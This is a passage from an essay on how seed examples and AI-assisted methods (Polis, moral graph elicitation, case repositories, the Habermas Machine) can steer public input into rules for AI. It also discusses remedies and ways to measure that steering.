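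An organizer who runs one conversation with set A and one with set B could therefore get different results even if the seeds had no effect. She first needs to know how much conversations with the same seeds differ. Suppose privacy accounts for 30% and 34% of the proposals in two conversations with set A, and 20% and 24% in two with set B. Conversations with the same seeds differ by 4 points, while those with different seeds differ by 10 points on average. The extra 6 points suggest that the seeds matter, although four conversations are too few to rule out chance.

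A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity lasts by showing people download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. The false popularity of most songs became real over time, but this didn't happen for the market as a whole. Seeds might similarly have a lasting influence on some topics and not on others. An organizer can check by comparing A and B on early proposals and again on late ones. If the gap shrinks, the seeds' influence is fading.

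The effect could be weaker in a wiki survey. Polis participants don't see a count of earlier votes on the card they are voting on, and people probably hold moral views more firmly than opinions about unfamiliar songs. But participants also add their own statements, which gives conversations another way to diverge. The Polis software error of 2025–2026 changed the order of statements but not the seeds, so it can't replace this kind of test.

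### Remedies with some experimental support

Nobody appears to have tested any remedy for steering on rules for AI. Experiments on other tasks support three of them.

An organizer can ask people to submit proposals before they see anyone else's statements, so that seeds can't influence those proposals. The best evidence comes from design tasks, where people covered more categories if they saw examples after twenty minutes instead of at the start. *Democratic classification of free-format survey responses with a network-based framework* (Kawamoto and Aoki, 2019) describes a practical version for surveys. Respondents answer in their own words, then see a few randomly chosen answers from other people and mark any that resemble their own. Software groups the answers by these marks, so the organizer's staff don't have to decide which answers belong together.

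Kawamoto and Aoki used the method in an American election poll with 117 responses and a survey of 258 university graduates. Neither survey had a comparison group, so the results show that the method is workable but not that it reduces steering. They also warn that people who haven't seen other answers may understand the question in different ways. Anthropic's pilots without seeds had a similar problem.

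An organizer can reduce this drawback by letting people revise their rules after they see the seeds, and keeping both versions. The difference between the versions also measures steering. Some people would change their rules on second thought anyway, so a random group should get the chance to revise without seeing any seeds.

The second remedy with experimental support is to use atypical examples. People will usually think of privacy without help, so a rule about how a chatbot should treat someone who is grieving is a more useful example. The studies of food, Medicaid recipients and design all support this. But the example's subject may then come up far more often than it would have unprompted, so the organizer shouldn't treat the number of proposals about grief as a measure of how much the public cares about it, particularly if everyone saw the same example.

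Organizers can avoid pushing everyone in the same direction by showing each person different examples, drawn at random from a growing pool. One person might see rules about grief and copyright, and the next rules about privacy and children. In the experiment with birthday messages, people who saw diverse examples wrote more diverse messages. Salganik and Levy's platform and Polis already draw statements partly at random, though both pools begin with statements supplied by the organizer.

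Drawing examples at random spreads their influence but doesn't remove a slant in the pool. If 40% of the pool is about harm, 40% of the examples people see will be about harm on average. Drawing at most one example from each theme would correct this, but the organizer would have to define the themes. The pool can also shift as early participants' ideas prompt similar ones. Random draws may be most useful for measurement. If the organizer records which examples each person saw, she can compare people who saw a rule about grief with people who arrived at about the same time and didn't.

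### Remedies that are only recommendations so far

An organizer could show the format with examples from an unrelated subject, such as rules for a public library: "The library should let people renew books online." This would show people that a rule is one general sentence without showing them any value for AI. The census experiment, where examples led to more specific answers without much copying, gives some reason to think this could work. But a library rule can't show what a chatbot is able to do, so it may not prevent proposals that are out of scope. It can also steer people toward one kind of value. People who read "Visitors must not eat near the books" may write more prohibitions, much as people who saw hostile-looking creatures invented other hostile features. Showing both a permission and a prohibition would be safer than showing either alone.

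Seeds can also come from interviews, so that they at least reflect the public's concerns and wording. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) took this approach for a Polis conversation about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They used the first 25 replies from an earlier set of interviews as seeds, which kept them from picking favorites. They ran a second conversation with Anthropic's seeds and its general question about rules for a chatbot. Each had 300 participants. The two conversations differed in both their questions and their seeds, so we can't tell from them whether seeds from interviews steer people less.

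Seeds drawn from interviews may steer people just as much as seeds the organizers write themselves, but toward what the interviewees happened to mention. Interviews also take time, and the resulting list can still be incomplete, as Schuman and Presser found with their second list of job preferences.

Leaving the seeds out of the final selection removes only their direct effect. In Anthropic's public constitution, this would have affected nine of the 75 principles and removed one that participants supported, the only principle about torture and slavery. It also penalizes ideas for having been seeds, since participants who agree with a seed have little reason to write it again. A fairer rule would keep a seed if enough people had proposed the same idea before seeing it. To apply that rule, organizers have to collect proposals before showing the seeds and keep the duplicates.

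Finally, organizers can publish their seeds, a record of who saw them, and a second analysis that leaves the seeds out. This lets other people estimate the steering, though it doesn't reduce it. Gelauff advises organizers to document in advance how they will decide which statements to accept, and to run their own analysis once a conversation has closed. He also wants platforms to record what each participant saw, because Polis exports rarely include this or the time of each moderation decision. These records may need protection because they could make some participants easier to identify.

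An organizer who compares Polis' original report with her own analysis without the seeds could attribute to the seeds a difference that came from the method. Polis updates its opinion groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous result. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, without removing any seeds, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Such changes can also affect measures that depend on the groups, such as group-aware consensus. She can avoid this problem by recalculating the groups once with the seeds and once without them, and comparing those two results.

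Deleting votes on the seeds could also drop early participants from the analysis. Polis normally counts only people with at least seven votes when it forms groups, and early participants may have voted on little besides the seeds. The organizer should keep the same people in both versions.

### Interviews and stories

Some projects don't use seed rules. In moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed and tried with 500 Americans, a chatbot interviews people about their values. Each participant chose one of three situations: the question about abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 asked what the person would pay attention to when responding, then turned the answers into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The person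 could ask for changes to the card.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added an arrow between the two values. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Participants supply their experiences and judgments, but the organizer still chooses the situations and decides what counts as a value. Klingefjord and colleagues don't count slogans or rules as values, and their chatbot keeps asking questions until an answer fits their definition. One participant first wrote that abortion is murder. Her card was titled "Religious Adherence" and said that ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she couldn't encourage people to follow other religions. The chatbot reassured her and asked again. She refused again,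 then finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians".

Klingefjord and colleagues think moving away from slogans protects against political campaigns. It may, but this participant's original view about abortion doesn't appear on her card. The method can also replace a participant's card with a similar one from an earlier participant. When the researchers checked these replacements afterward, 95% of people felt the card represented them well.

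The stories leave even more room for steering, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. In their study, 89% of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph, but people can be satisfied with a process that has steered them. Organizers could test for steering directly by showing half of the participants a story in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally persuasive story about the opposite change. If most people in both groups thought the person had become wiser, the stories would be responsible for much of the result.

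### Cases instead of principles

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking people to judge specific cases instead of general rules. The researchers worked out the process for legal advice, starting with 33 cases, many from a Reddit forum where people ask legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells users' data asks about legal strategy. Twenty legal experts discussed which details would change the right response, such as whether children play the game. GPT-4 then wrote variations of the case with different details of those kinds. In the last step, members of the public rate possible responses and can edit the cases.

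Real questions probably reflect people's problems better than examples written by the organizer's staff. But the organizer still selects the cases and experts, and an AI writes the variations. The public also rates only five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question. Feng and colleagues based these on how OpenAI's models already responded. Someone who thinks a chatbot should help the user find a free legal clinic can't choose that as a separate option. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the case-based approach as "alignment by detailed example", so examples are essential to the method. *Case Repositories* reports no results from the public, so it doesn't show how much the choice of cases would matter.

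### Private opinions and AI drafts

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, starts with opinions people write in private. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants, usually in groups of five, had five minutes to write their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The AI drafted statements that the group might agree on, and participants ranked them and criticized the winner. The AI then wrote new versions.

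When people chose between a statement by the AI and one by a human mediator, they preferred the AI's 56% of the time. In another experiment, participants ranked the AI's revisions higher when it had read their criticism than when it hadn't. The final statements therefore depended partly on what participants wrote, which few of these projects have tested.

Organizers supply the questions, and in Tessler and colleagues' study, examples influenced those questions. The researchers gave a language model a small set of sample questions, had it generate more, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500.

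The AI also writes every statement that the group ranks. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that the AI may draft 32 candidates, predict how each participant would rank them, and show people only the winner or the top few. If the predictions are worse for people who struggle to express their views, those people may never see a draft they would have liked. Participants' opinions also moved closer together during the process, though Tessler and colleagues conclude that bias in the AI didn't cause this. An organizer who wants to know what people thought beforehand should still keep their first answers as a separate result.

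### Newer projects

Recent projects collect more of people's own words but often use AI to ask the questions or process the answers. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that starts with fixed questions about people's background, an important relationship and their work, then asks follow-up questions. This avoids suggesting any rules, but someone who has just talked about an important relationship may have family or friendship in mind if the next question is about values. Varying the order of these questions from person to person would show whether this happens.

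In Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up to OpenAI's collective alignment project, people could add their own criteria, but OpenAI still supplied the requests, the answers and some of the criteria. OpenAI built the requests around 12 principles from its Model Spec, so values outside the Spec were less likely to come up.

Bell and colleagues wrote a constitution from two existing collections of people's own words: annotators' reasons for preferring one answer to another, and responses to PRISM's open question about how an AI should behave. The annotators mostly wrote about direct and correct answers, while PRISM's participants wrote much more about tone, fairness and safety. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the people and tasks both differed. But the difference fits Bell and colleagues' warning that annotators' reasons depend heavily on the requests they see and on how the model already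 behaves. If a model never gives cruel answers, few annotators will think to object to cruelty.

The researchers then used GPT-4.1 with a few-shot prompt to split each PRISM answer into separate principles and to summarize groups of similar ones. In the example they print, a participant asks for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses, remembers past conversations and is "always" respectful. The model's list includes all of these except respect. The model may have treated respect as a repeat of friendliness, though people can want one without the other. An organizer could catch such omissions by showing participants the principles the model took from their answers and asking what is missing.
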